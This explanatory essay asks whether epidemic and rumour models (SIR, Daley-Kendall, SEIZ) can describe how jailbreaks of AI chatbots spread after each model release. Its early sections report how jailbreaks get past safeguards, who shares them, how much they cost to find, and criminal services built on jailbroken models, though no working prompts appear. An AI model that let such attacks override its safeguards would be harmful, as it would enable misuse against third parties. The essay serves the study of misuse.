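# Can rumour-contagion models track the spread of jailbreaks after an AI model's release?

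## Jailbreaks, exposure and the idea of contagion

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies that release chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for a weapon, and many also filter inputs and outputs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets past these safeguards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, defines it by intent, as an attack by the model's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so a failed attempt counts too. This difference affects counts of jailbreaks on a forum, because a prompt that works on one request or model often fails on the next. Researchers therefore report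 an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which a jailbreak gets a substantive forbidden answer.

Once someone finds a jailbreak, people can post the text or a screenshot, and others can copy it, alter it and post it again, until interest fades or the prompt stops working. Rumours and infections seem to follow a similar course, and there are mathematical models of both. How well the comparison holds depends on who shares the jailbreak and what is supposed to be spreading.

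### Who shares jailbreaks, and why

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and screenshots of jailbreaks soon became common on Twitter and Reddit. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models over the next two months, starting with the most active posters. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some wanted to show that companies had less control over their models than they claimed, and a few did it for a living. Many mentioned the social credit, including one who recalled a ChatGPT post that about 100,000 people saw. None said they wanted to do harm, though the researchers acknowledge that a criminal would probably not have told them.

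Those 28 were enthusiasts. The best figures for ordinary users come from Grosse and Ebert (2025), *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a mid-2024 survey of 906 weekly chatbot users in the UK. About 28% of those who answered, or roughly two in three of those who remembered a refusal, had tried at least once to get something the chatbot had refused. Their reasons were entertainment, testing the limits and looking for specific information, in nearly equal numbers. This is a very broad idea of jailbreaking, and it includes one respondent who wanted help with a gory scene for a book. The questions covered refusals, attempts and motives, but not where people got their wording, and many of these users may never have seen anyone else's jailbreak.

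Fiction and role-play are a separate motive for jailbreaking. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for companion apps, reports that many Replika users felt a real loss when the app removed erotic role-play, and that the company reversed the decision. This is evidence of demand for unrestricted chatbots rather than of jailbreaking, and sexual content made up under 8% of the study's posts about relationships.

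Jailbreaks are also used for crime. In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) reported that a Russian-speaking developer had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A month later, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd described a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals that, according to security researchers, resold jailbroken access to Grok.

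### Why a release starts a new round

Inie and colleagues write that in the first months of public chatbots, people published the failures of each major company's new model within hours of its release. This was partly because there was a new model to break, and partly because jailbreaks can stop working as companies update their models against known attacks. One early prompt family, a cluster of near-identical jailbreaks, stopped spreading after October 2023, and *Do Anything Now* (2023) suggests patching as a possible cause.

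Tests on successive models also suggest that newer models are usually harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published jailbreak methods against 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that success rates were mostly lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The institute's testers still found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. Updates can also weaken a model's resistance: in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 held up much better than Opus 4.8, but the point release that followed lost most of that improvement.

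A release can therefore stop many old jailbreak prompts from working while giving people who had lost interest a reason to look again. This complicates a contagion model because releases act like new strains that arrive every few months, on dates a company chooses.

### Five steps that often run together

Headlines about a jailbreak "spreading" tend not to distinguish between seeing it, sharing it, trying it, succeeding with it, and doing harm with it. Exposure means seeing the jailbreak. A misuse event, the last of these, is an actual use of a model to produce harmful output. A researcher who tests a jailbreak and reports it has not caused a misuse event.

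The steps also don't form a strict sequence. People repost jailbreaks they have never tried. The UK survey suggests that many people try to get past refusals with their own wording. A customer of a paid service can do harm with a jailbreak that only the seller has read. Much misuse needs no jailbreak. For example, the scammers described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly asked ChatGPT for translations and promotional text, which it supplied.

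No single party can watch all five.

| Step | Forum or chat server | Social platform | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Members, visitors, votes | Views | Nothing |
| Passing on | Posts and copies on the same site | Reposts and quotes | Nothing directly |
| Trying | Only what users report | Only what users report | Prompts sent to models it hosts |
| Succeeding | Screenshots and boasts | Screenshots and boasts | The model's answers, which someone must grade |
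| Doing harm | Rarely anything | Harm posted on the platform itself | Requests and answers, seldom what followed |

The exposure counts in the top row are rough. On X (formerly Twitter), every logged-in user who sees a post adds to its view count, including the author, according to X's *About view counts*. X's developer documentation says that one person who sees a post twice makes two impressions, so 100,000 views may stand for far fewer people. In September 2025, Reddit replaced the member counts displayed for its forums with counts of visitors and contributions, because membership often reflected a forum's age more than its current activity (Tubefilter, 2025). The newer counts are a better proxy for exposure, but a series that spans the change combines two different measures. Exposure on chat servers is even harder for outsiders to measure, since many servers admit only members. These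 servers matter a great deal, because 42.9% of the jailbreaks that *PrompTrend* (2025) gathered from online communities appeared first on Discord.

Whether a jailbreak counts as successful depends on judgement as well as access. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic methods for judging whether a jailbreak had worked, and found that their agreement with human judges varied substantially, even when they used the same underlying model. An evaluator that counts vague or useless answers as successes inflates the success rate.

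AI companies see more of the harm done with their models than anyone else does, but they still don't see much of it. OpenAI believes that one romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and its investigators could not check the sums. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) predicted that such actors would soon run models on their own machines, where no company could see what they were doing. According to the user, the wider effort that included the campaign against the prime minister was already running models this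 way.

### The SIR model

Compartmental models sort a population into classes and give the rates at which people move between them. The best known is the SIR model, which goes back to work on epidemics that W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published in 1927. It has three classes: S, the susceptible, who could catch the disease; I, the infectious, who have it and can pass it on; and R, the removed, who have recovered and are immune, or have died. The three add up to the whole population, N.

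Two rates drive everything. Suppose that each infectious person would infect β others a day if everyone around them were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of them are, so each infectious person causes βS/N new cases a day, and all of them together cause βSI/N. Meanwhile infectious people recover at a rate γ, which makes the average infectious period 1/γ days. In symbols:

- dS/dt = −βSI/N. The susceptible class shrinks by the number of new infections.
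- dI/dt = βSI/N − γI. The infectious class gains the new infections and loses the recoveries.
- dR/dt = γI. The removed class gains the recoveries.

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the number of people one case infects when everybody else is susceptible. Here it equals β/γ, the number of infections a case causes per day times the average number of days it is infectious. An outbreak dies out if R₀ is below 1. If R₀ is above 1, cases grow almost exponentially at first, at the rate β − γ, and peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀. The outbreak ends before everyone has been infected. The share z that is ever infected satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z), which gives about 80% for R₀ = 2.

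Applied to a jailbreak, the SIR model would use S for people who have not seen it, I for those now passing it on, and R for those who have stopped. The model assumes that everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious, but most people who see a jailbreak never repost it. A modeller can leave out these silent viewers and count only posters in I, but then the model no longer describes the view counts that make up most of the data. Rumour models address part of this problem by separating spreaders from stiflers, who know the rumour but have stopped repeating it. Some models fitted to Twitter also add classes for delayed adopters and sceptics.

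The other large assumption, built into the term βSI/N, is even mixing, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This is plainly false on social media. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed put the active circle on Twitter at a dozen or so, while a few prolific accounts served as public libraries of jailbreaks. OpenAI noticed something similar in propaganda. Some of the social media posts that one operation generated in a single batch drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter far more than the use of AI. If jailbreaks behave like that, an average R₀ is little help in predicting how far any one of them will spread, which would depend largely on whether a big account picked it up. A newspaper story is a more extreme case because it reaches thousands of people who have had no contact with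 a spreader, and the basic SIR equations have no term for such an external push.

### Three tests for a model

A contagion model might "track" a jailbreak by describing the past curve of its spread, predicting the rest of the curve from its beginning, or predicting misuse from the curve. Each task is harder than the one before, and success at the first is weak evidence that a model can do the other two.

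To describe a curve, researchers take the finished record, such as daily posts about a jailbreak, and adjust β, γ, N and the starting number of spreaders until the model's output lies close to it. A close fit is easy to get with four adjustable numbers and a record that rises once and falls once. It also doesn't show that contagion was at work, because a burst of news coverage followed by boredom produces a similar curve.

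Prediction is harder because the modeller must estimate the parameters before the peak, when the data constrain them least. For example, one disease might have β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 a day, and another β = 1.25 and γ = 1. In both, early cases grow at a rate of 0.25 a day and double in a little under three days. But R₀ is 2 for the first and 1.25 for the second, so the first eventually infects about 80% of the population and the second about 37%. Quite different parameter values can therefore fit the early data equally well, which is known as an identifiability problem. Epidemiologists can often measure the infectious period separately by following patients, but there is no obvious way to measure how long a person goes on sharing a prompt, or N, the number of people who might ever care about it. A fair test would fit the model to the first days only, forecast the rest, and compare the result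 with a simple extrapolation. Even a good forecast can suddenly fail if the company patches the AI model.

Predicting misuse requires a different quantity from exposure: the expected number of people who do harm with a jailbreak. Along the most direct route, this is the number who see the jailbreak, times the share of them who try it, the share of those who succeed, and the share of those who go on to do harm. If 100,000 people see a jailbreak, one in a hundred tries it, one in fifty of those succeeds, and one in ten of those does harm, the expected number is two. If the success rate were one in five, it would be twenty, even though the exposure curve would be the same.

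The figures in that example are invented, but success rates do vary about as widely. When *PrompTrend* tested jailbreaks collected from online communities, they worked between 1% and 3% of the time on average, depending on the site they came from. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models in July 2026. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, and some of the jailbreaks that worked used pieces from public forums. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it was more than $14,000, if one existed at all. Two jailbreaks with the same number of views could therefore lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on which model they were for. To predict misuse from exposure, a forecaster would need the shares of people who try, succeed and do harm to stay fairly steady from one case to the next, or a way to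 measure those shares early. The forecaster would also need a count of misuse events to check the forecast against.

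## Daley and Kendall's rumour model and listeners who never repeat it

In the SIR model, infectious people recover after a time, whoever they meet, but people often stop passing on news because everyone they tell has already heard it. Daley and Kendall (1964) announced a model based on this idea in *Epidemics and Rumours*, a short note in *Nature*. Two other researchers had already compared the spread of information to that of disease, and Daley and Kendall warned that even the qualitative results "need not necessarily be as expected" from that comparison. The full model followed in 1965. Daley and Gani (1999), in *Rumours*, trace rumour models back to 1948, but Daley and Kendall's model became the standard one, together with a variant from 1973.

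### Three classes and three kinds of meeting

The model divides a population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour, spreaders, who are passing it on, and stiflers, who know it but have stopped. People meet in pairs, at random. Only meetings that involve a spreader change anything:

- A spreader meets an ignorant. The ignorant hears the rumour and becomes a spreader, and the first spreader carries on.
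- A spreader meets a stifler. The spreader learns that the rumour is old news and becomes a stifler.
- Two spreaders meet. Each finds that the other already knows, and both become stiflers.

Nobody in this model gets bored or forgets. A spreader who met only ignorants would go on talking for ever.

Daniel Maki and Maynard Thompson published the variant in a 1973 textbook. Hayes (2005) went back to both originals for *Rumours and Errours* and reports that Maki and Thompson described the rumour in terms of telephone calls, and counted only the calls that spreaders make. When one spreader rings another, only the caller becomes a stifler. The same share of people never hear the rumour in both versions, because calls between spreaders are twice as frequent as meetings between them in the original model, but each call creates one stifler instead of two. The calls are twice as frequent because either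 spreader can ring the other.

Hayes's first program mistakenly combined rules from the two versions. It always picked a spreader to start each meeting, as in the telephone version, but silenced both parties when two spreaders met, as in the original. In its simulations 28.5% of the population never heard the rumour, but the correct figure for both models is 20.3%. A third figure, 23.8%, appears in the literature. *Rumours with general initial conditions* (Belen and Pearce, 2004) attributes it to a typographic error. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (Ben-Ari, Lebensztayn and Santos, 2025), it was Maki and Thompson's own approximation, which Aidan Sudbury corrected with a proof in 1985.

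### Why a fifth of the population never hears

The 20.3% comes from treating the population as so large that random variation averages out. Let x be the share of people who are still ignorant, y the share who are spreading the rumour, and 1 − x − y the share who are stiflers. One unit of time is the time each spreader takes to meet one person.

A fraction x of the people a spreader meets are ignorant, so ignorants turn into spreaders at the rate xy:

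dx/dt = −xy

The spreaders gain those people. They also lose one spreader each time a spreader meets someone who already knows, which happens in a fraction 1 − x of meetings:

dy/dt = xy − y(1 − x) = y(2x − 1)

The bracket is positive while x is above one half, so the number of spreaders grows until half the population has heard the rumour and then shrinks.

To find where it ends, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

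dy/dx = −2 + 1/x

At the start nearly everyone is ignorant and hardly anyone is spreading, so x = 1 and y = 0. Integrating from there gives:

y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

At the peak, x is one half, so y is 1 − ln 2, or about 31% of the population. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, proved that the peak approaches this value in both versions of the model as the population grows, even when chance is included.

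The rumour is over when y returns to zero, that is, when ln x = 2(x − 1), or equivalently:

x = e^(2(x − 1))

One solution is x = 1, in which nobody passes the rumour on. The other is x ≈ 0.203, which means about 80% of people hear the rumour and 20% never do. Some people never hear it because the last spreader meets someone who already knows the rumour, and stops, before everyone has been told.

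### Why the rumour always takes off

The SIR model leads to the same equation when R₀ is 2. Substituting I = y/2 also turns the two rumour equations into SIR equations with β = 2 and γ = 1, so the number of spreaders over time has exactly the shape of an epidemic curve. This makes it hard to tell from a curve of daily posts why people stopped posting. They may have stopped because their audience already knew, or because they lost interest after a while, and both mechanisms can produce the same curve.

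The two models differ in how an outbreak begins. In an epidemic, patients start to recover on the first day, so an infection that each case passes to fewer than one other person soon dies out. The first spreader of a rumour has nobody to silence them. While x is close to 1, dy/dt is close to y, so the number of spreaders grows. If spreaders met people half as often, the rumour would take twice as long but still reach 80% of the population. Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, calls this a hair-trigger effect, meaning that however few people start the rumour, it reaches a substantial share of the population, and the size of that share hardly depends on how few they were. In a small population, chance can still stop the rumour. A few runs of Hayes's program ended with 99% of people ignorant, probably because the first two spreaders happened to meet again almost at once.

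In Daley and Kendall's model, even a weakly spreading rumour can take off because spreaders continue until they meet someone who already knows it. Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, also let spreaders stop spontaneously because they forget or lose interest. This gives the model the same threshold as the SIR model, so a rumour spreads widely only if the average spreader recruits more than one other before losing interest. Stifling doesn't affect the threshold because it requires two people who know the rumour to meet, and at the start very few people know it.

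The threshold applies when everyone has a similar number of contacts. Nekovee and colleagues found that the threshold shrinks almost to zero in very large networks where a few people, called hubs, have an enormous number of contacts. But hubs help spread a rumour less than they help spread a disease. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, explains that hubs hear a rumour early, soon run into others who know it, and stop spreading it before they have told most of their contacts.

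Belen and Pearce studied what happens when many people start spreading a rumour at once, as they might after a television report. As these initial spreaders come to make up nearly the whole population, the share of everyone else who never hears the rumour rises from 20% towards 1/e, or about 37%, because the spreaders quickly silence one another. Fewer people are left uninformed overall, but only because the broadcast itself informed so many.

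### Adding people who hear and never spread

In the basic model, everyone who hears the rumour becomes a spreader, at least briefly. People leave the ignorant class at the rate xy in the first equation, and all of them enter the spreading class in the second. Every stifler was once a spreader. So if 80% of people in the model hear the rumour, 80% also pass it on or try to.

Online sharing is very different. In *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011) followed 3,553 stories on Digg, a site where voting for a news story also showed it to the voter's followers. When exactly one of the people a user followed had voted for a story, the user voted for it 1.3% of the time. Some users who didn't vote had not logged in and never saw the story, so the share of viewers who voted was probably higher, but it can't have been close to 100%.

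Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010), in *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model*, add the class missing from Daley and Kendall's model, people who hear the rumour but never repeat it. An ignorant who hears the rumour becomes a spreader with a fixed probability, and otherwise becomes "uninterested". *Emergence of influential spreaders in modified rumor models* (2012) introduces much the same behaviour, under the name apathy, as a possible way to make rumour models more realistic. A model of jailbreaks needs this non-spreading exposed class to describe views as well as posts.

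Suppose a share d of those who hear become spreaders, and that meeting anyone who knows the rumour, including the uninterested, silences a spreader. The equation for ignorants stays the same. Spreaders now gain only dxy:

dy/dt = dxy − y(1 − x) = y((1 + d)x − 1)

Dividing and integrating as before gives y = (1 + d)(1 − x) + ln x, so the final share of ignorants solves:

ln x + (1 + d)(1 − x) = 0

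Setting d = 1 gives the basic model, in which about 80% of people hear the rumour. With d = 0.1, x is 0.824, so about 18% of people hear the rumour. Only a tenth of them repeat it, so under 2% of the population ever spreads it. Spreading also starts to decline much earlier, when 9% of people have heard the rumour and only about one person in 200 is spreading it.

For small values of d, roughly 2d of the population hears the rumour and 2d² spreads it. Halving d, people's willingness to share, therefore cuts the audience by half and the number of spreaders by three quarters. Any d above zero is still enough for the rumour to reach some fixed share of the population. This result again assumes that spreaders never lose interest on their own. If they lose interest after five contacts on average, and one listener in ten takes up the rumour, each spreader recruits an average of half a new spreader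 and the rumour dies out.

The assumption that every knower can silence a spreader deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It makes sense in conversation, where a bored listener says "I know". Online, most viewers say nothing, and the person who posted has no idea whether they had seen it before. Suppose instead that only people who have spread the rumour themselves can silence a spreader. They make up a share d of those who know, so the loss term shrinks by the same factor as the gain term:

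dy/dt = dxy − dy(1 − x) = dy(2x − 1)

A smaller d now means fewer spreaders and a slower rumour. About 80% of people still hear it, as in the basic model, even if only one listener in ten ever passes it on.

| Assumption | Ever hear | Ever spread | Spreading at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listener spreads; anyone who knows can silence a spreader | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| One listener in ten spreads; anyone who knows can silence a spreader | 18% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
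| One in ten spreads; only present and past spreaders can silence a spreader | 80% | 8% | 3% |
| One in ten spreads; anyone who knows can silence a spreader; spreaders also tire after 20 contacts on average | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The second and third rows have the same proportion of silent listeners, yet one audience is more than four times the size of the other. Lebensztayn and colleagues give the general rule behind this for the telephone version. If a spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour stops spreading it with probability a, the final audience depends only on the ratio d/a. We therefore can't calculate either d or a from the audience size alone. In principle, we could calculate d by dividing the number of people who posted by the number who saw, but a depends on posters' thoughts, which counts of views and posts don't record.

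### Does a jailbreak go stale?

Stifling requires spreaders who care whether their audience already knows. Some jailbreakers surely do, since many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned social credit, and posting what everyone has seen earns little of it. A reply of "old" under such a post would have the same effect as meeting a stifler in the model.

But a jailbreak is also a tool. A rumour has little left to offer someone who has heard it, whereas a jailbreak keeps working for the person who has it, and for any friend who asks for it, until the company patches the model. It is no less useful when other people know about it, but their knowing may make a patch more likely, which is a reason to keep quiet. This reason is strongest when hardly anyone else knows the jailbreak, and weakens once it is so widely known that secrecy is pointless. Stifling, by contrast, is weakest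 at the start and grows as more people find out. A model in which stifling is the only thing that stops people from sharing would therefore be most wrong about the jailbreaks that people most want to protect.

Newcomers can keep finding jailbreaks on the accounts that served as public libraries for as long as the posts stay up, so exposure can rise even after sharing has ended. In the rumour model, nobody new hears the rumour once the last spreader stops, so the equation for ignorants would need an extra term for people who find the jailbreak by searching.

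Whether someone knows a working jailbreak also depends on the model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 4.7% of them worked at least nine times in ten on every model. A jailbreak that was reliable on one model was more likely to be reliable on another if the two shared a base model. Someone who knows a prompt may therefore still want to hear that it works on a newly released model. That news could turn a stifler back into a spreader, a change that neither Daley and Kendall's model nor the telephone version allows.

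Even for ordinary information, the evidence that people share things because they are new is mixed. In *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, an analysis of Twitter data was consistent with the idea that novelty predicts sharing. The same researchers' experiments, which controlled novelty more precisely, found no such link, and participants instead shared what agreed with their existing beliefs. These results are a reason not to assume that stifling occurs, although neither concerns jailbreaks. The experiments also tested whether information was new to the sharer, while stifling depends on whether it is new to the audience.

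Digg provides more direct evidence of why online spread stops. Most of the stories' cascades, the chains of votes from follower to follower, reached fewer than 0.1% of active users. Putting Digg's 1.3% into the model as d gives a similarly small figure, with about 2.6% of people hearing and one in 3,000 spreading. This similarity is weak evidence for the model, because voters on Digg could not fall silent in Daley and Kendall's sense. Each vote showed a story to all of the voter's followers at once, so the voter had nothing left to stop doing. Ver Steeg and colleagues traced the small cascades mainly to the audience. Most users who saw a story through people they followed had more than one of them voting for it, and these extra exposures barely raised the chance of a vote. In tightly knit groups, much of a story's apparent reach consisted of the same people seeing it again. A jailbreak that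 circulates among a few overlapping groups could stop in the same way, even if its posters remained just as keen to share it.

Where stifling does occur, it adds to the identifiability problem. Suppose one viewer in ten passes on each of two jailbreaks. Spreaders of the first stop as soon as they meet someone who already knows it, while spreaders of the second have a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each such meeting. Early on, hardly anyone knows either jailbreak, so their growth curves look alike, but the first eventually reaches 18% of the population and the second 80%.

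Differences between sites might help to show afterwards why people stopped sharing a jailbreak. In Ducasse's model, people belong to separate communities with links between them. When they judge staleness by their own community alone, the news crosses the network as a wave, and sharing fades first where it arrived first. If posts of a jailbreak declined in that order while it still worked, stifling would be a plausible explanation, though boredom could leave the same pattern. If they declined everywhere in the week of a model update, a patch would be the more likely cause. The pattern is harder to interpret when people also judge staleness by what they see in other communities. In Ducasse's simulations, this long-range stifling could leave isolated pockets where the news had caught on, separated by communities it had barely reached.

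## Delayed adopters and sceptics in models fitted to Twitter

Many models of social media have a class of "exposed" people, but the word has two meanings. In epidemiology, an exposed person has caught the disease and will become infectious after a delay. On social media, an exposed person has usually just seen a post, and most people who see one never react. They are like the uninterested listeners that Lebensztayn and colleagues added to the rumour model. A modeller who confuses the two meanings will expect everyone who silently views a jailbreak to post it eventually.

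### What a delay does to the curve

The SEIR model is the SIR model with a delayed class, E, between S and I. People leave E at a rate σ, so the average delay is 1/σ days:

- dS/dt = −βSI/N
- dE/dt = βSI/N − σE
- dI/dt = σE − γI
- dR/dt = γI

People leave E only by moving into I, so everyone who is exposed eventually adopts. The delay doesn't change how many people an infectious person infects per day or how long they stay infectious, so R₀ is still β/γ.

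It does slow the early growth. While nearly everyone is susceptible, E and I grow together at some rate r. Putting that into their equations gives (r + σ)E = βI and (r + γ)I = σE, and multiplying these together gives:

(r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ

If the contact rate β is 0.6 a day and the recovery rate γ is 0.2 a day, then without a delay the growth rate r is β − γ, or 40% a day, and the number of infectious people doubles in less than two days. With an average delay of ten days, σ is 0.1 a day and r falls to 10% a day, so doubling takes a week. In both cases, R₀ is 3 and about 94% of people eventually adopt.

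A forecaster who overlooked the delay would badly underestimate how many people eventually adopt. From growth of 10% a day and γ = 0.2, they would infer that β = 0.3 and R₀ = 1.5, and the SIR model would then predict that 58% of people ever adopt.

Delays seem likely with jailbreaks, since someone might save a prompt for the weekend or until a new model comes out. But a release would end many people's wait on the same day. The SEIR model can't describe this because people leave its exposed group (E) at a constant rate.

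### Sceptics and Feynman diagrams

The SEIZ model has one class for people who take up an idea after a delay and another for people who reject it. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, developed it to study how physicists after the Second World War took up Feynman diagrams, a pictorial method for organising calculations in quantum theory. They counted authors who used the diagrams by going page by page through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. Learning the method took time, and some physicists resisted it, including Lev Landau, who blocked any discussion of the diagrams in his Moscow seminar.

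The model sorts physicists into susceptibles (S), people still absorbing the idea (E), adopters (I) and sceptics (Z):

- dS/dt = Λ − βSI/N − bSZ/N − μS
- dE/dt = (1 − p)βSI/N + (1 − l)bSZ/N − ρEI/N − εE − μE
- dI/dt = pβSI/N + ρEI/N + εE − μI
- dZ/dt = lbSZ/N − μZ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | Contact rate between susceptibles and adopters |
| p | Chance that meeting an adopter makes a susceptible adopt at once; otherwise the person enters E |
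| b | Contact rate between susceptibles and sceptics |
| l | Chance that meeting a sceptic makes a susceptible a sceptic; otherwise the person enters E |
| ε | Rate at which people in E adopt on their own, after 1/ε on average |
| ρ | Rate at which people in E adopt because of further contact with adopters |
| Λ | Number of newcomers who join the field each year |
| μ | Rate at which people leave the field or drop the idea |

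The ρ term represents repeated contact, in which one meeting interests someone and a later one persuades them. A sceptic can also move a listener into E by drawing attention to the idea while arguing against it.

The SEIZ model fitted the American data best. Its curve missed the count of adopters by 1.5 authors per data point on average, compared with 2.0 for a version without sceptics and 2.8 for the SIR model. For the Soviet Union, adding sceptics did not improve the fit.

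A good fit did not determine the parameter values. For Japan, the best-fitting R₀ was about 50 in the SIR model, 150 in the version without sceptics and 75 in the SEIZ model, although their average errors were all between 1.6 and 1.8 authors. In the American SEIZ fit, four of the eight rates and probabilities ended within about 1% of the limits that Bettencourt and colleagues had set, so those values reflect the choice of limits as much as the data. They also found that the model fitted equally well with or without a growing number of sceptics. Their best evidence for repeated contact came from letters and interviews, which showed that almost every adopter had dealt with other users of the diagrams several times before publishing.

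### Eight stories on Twitter

Jin, Dougherty and colleagues (2013) were the first to fit the SEIZ model to Twitter data, in *Epidemiological Modeling of News and Rumors on Twitter*. They used tweets about four news stories and four rumours, and redefined the classes to suit. I was people who had tweeted about the story, E was people who had seen it and would tweet later, and Z was people who had seen it and chosen not to tweet, whether or not they believed it. They left out Λ and μ because each story lasted only days. Nobody leaves class I in this version, so its size can only grow, like a running total of posts.

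The researchers knew neither the starting size of any class nor the total population, N. Twitter had about 175 million registered accounts, but some 90 million had no followers and 56 million followed nobody. They therefore treated the starting sizes as further unknowns and used a program to search for the values that minimised the sum of the squared differences between I and the number of tweets over time. The SEIZ model required fitting ten numbers. For comparison, they also fitted the SIS model, which has four and in which infected people become susceptible again.

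The table gives the errors relative to the size of the data, so 0.010 means about 1%.

| Story | Type | Tweets | SIS error | SEIZ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | News | 501,259 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| Pope Benedict's resignation | News | 31,365 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| Amuay refinery explosion | News | 49,015 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Michelle Obama at the Oscars | News | 3,762 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
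| Barack Obama injured | Rumour | 791 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| Mayan doomsday | Rumour | 11,833 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Fidel Castro near death | Rumour | 3,862 | 0.082 | 0.073 |
| Riots near Mexico City | Rumour | 4,838 | 0.096 | 0.053 |
| Average | | | 0.069 | 0.045 |

Most of the improvement came from the news stories, where the average error fell by more than half, compared with about a sixth for the rumours.

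The SEIZ model had a built-in advantage, however, because it can produce every rising curve that the SIS model can, and many others. The SIS model's rising curves are all logistic (S-shaped), and the SEIZ model produces the same curves when E and Z are empty and p is 1. With a thorough enough search for parameter values, it would never fit the same data worse than the SIS model. Its slightly larger error on the doomsday rumour therefore probably means that the search stopped before finding the best values, which may have happened with other stories too.

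The new meaning of Z also fits poorly with the equations, in which people become sceptics only by meeting sceptics. This made sense for physicists, because Landau could talk others out of using the diagrams. On Twitter, a sceptic is someone who says nothing, so it is hard to see how they could turn others into sceptics. People who see a tweet and ignore it, probably the majority, cannot move directly into Z, because contact with a poster sends them to I or E, and everyone in E eventually tweets.

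In the model fitted to tweets about the Boston bombing, nearly everyone soon became a sceptic through contact with sceptics. Most of the rest entered E, also through contact with sceptics, and later tweeted mainly of their own accord. Jin and colleagues concluded that media other than Twitter had done most to prompt the tweeting. This is plausible for a bombing that was on every news channel, but it means that their contagion model fitted best with hardly any contagion from one tweeter to the next, and described something closer to an outside influence.

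### Telling rumour from news

Jin and colleagues hoped that the fitted values would help to separate rumours from news. They calculated a ratio of the rates at which people enter and leave E:

R_SI = ((1 − p)β + (1 − l)b) / (ρ + ε)

The ratio was high for three of the news stories and low for all four rumours. It was also low for one true story, Michelle Obama's appearance at the Oscars. The researchers suggested that people might have discussed it like a rumour because she appeared only by video link. They thought the ratio could help detect rumours when used with other methods, but noted that they had studied finished records rather than stories in progress.

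Jin, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Misinformation Propagation in the Age of Twitter*, repeated the analysis on ten rumours and three news stories about Ebola. The news stories all had ratios above 25. Eight of the rumours had ratios of 6.4 or less, but the claim that the US government owned a patent on the virus had a ratio of 23, and the claim that Ebola could be airborne had a ratio of about 15. The researchers took these high values to mean that more people believed the two rumours. Taken together, this explanation and the one about the Oscars allow the ratio to measure either truth or belief, depending on the case. Neither study set a cut-off in advance and tested it on new stories.

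The formula is also questionable because it adds ρ and ε directly. In the equations, people leave E at the rate ρI/N + ε, so ρ has its full effect only when the whole population has adopted.

### Later fits, and tests on unseen data

Later studies used more data, but mostly measured success in the same way. In *CD-SEIZ*, Mutlu, Rajabi and Garibay (2020) fitted three models to 1,000 Twitter cascades about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. The models were SIS, SEIZ and their own extension of SEIZ, which has separate classes for retweets, quotes and replies. On the largest cascade, the errors were 2.7%, 2.1% and 1.3% respectively, falling as the models grew more complex.

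*A Comparative Evaluation of the SIR and SEIZ Epidemiological Models* (Maleki and Agarwal, 2025) fitted both models to six sets of tweets from 2020 and 2021, with hashtags for and against lockdowns, masks and vaccines. The SEIZ model had the smaller error on all six, averaging 8.6% against 26.25% for the SIR model. This may be partly because the data were running totals, as the paper's description of fitting an S-curve suggests. The I class of the SEIZ model can only rise, like a running total, while the I class of the SIR model falls as people recover.

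Extra classes don't always add anything. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2026) presents a model with six classes, three for a disease and three for misinformation about it. But the two halves never interact, and the misinformation half is just the ordinary SIR equations under other names. Letting its transmission rate vary with the sentiment, engagement and length of posts reduced the error on COVID-19 tweets by 5.5%. Sikosana and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of parameter values can produce similar curves, and that they did not run the robustness checks they propose.

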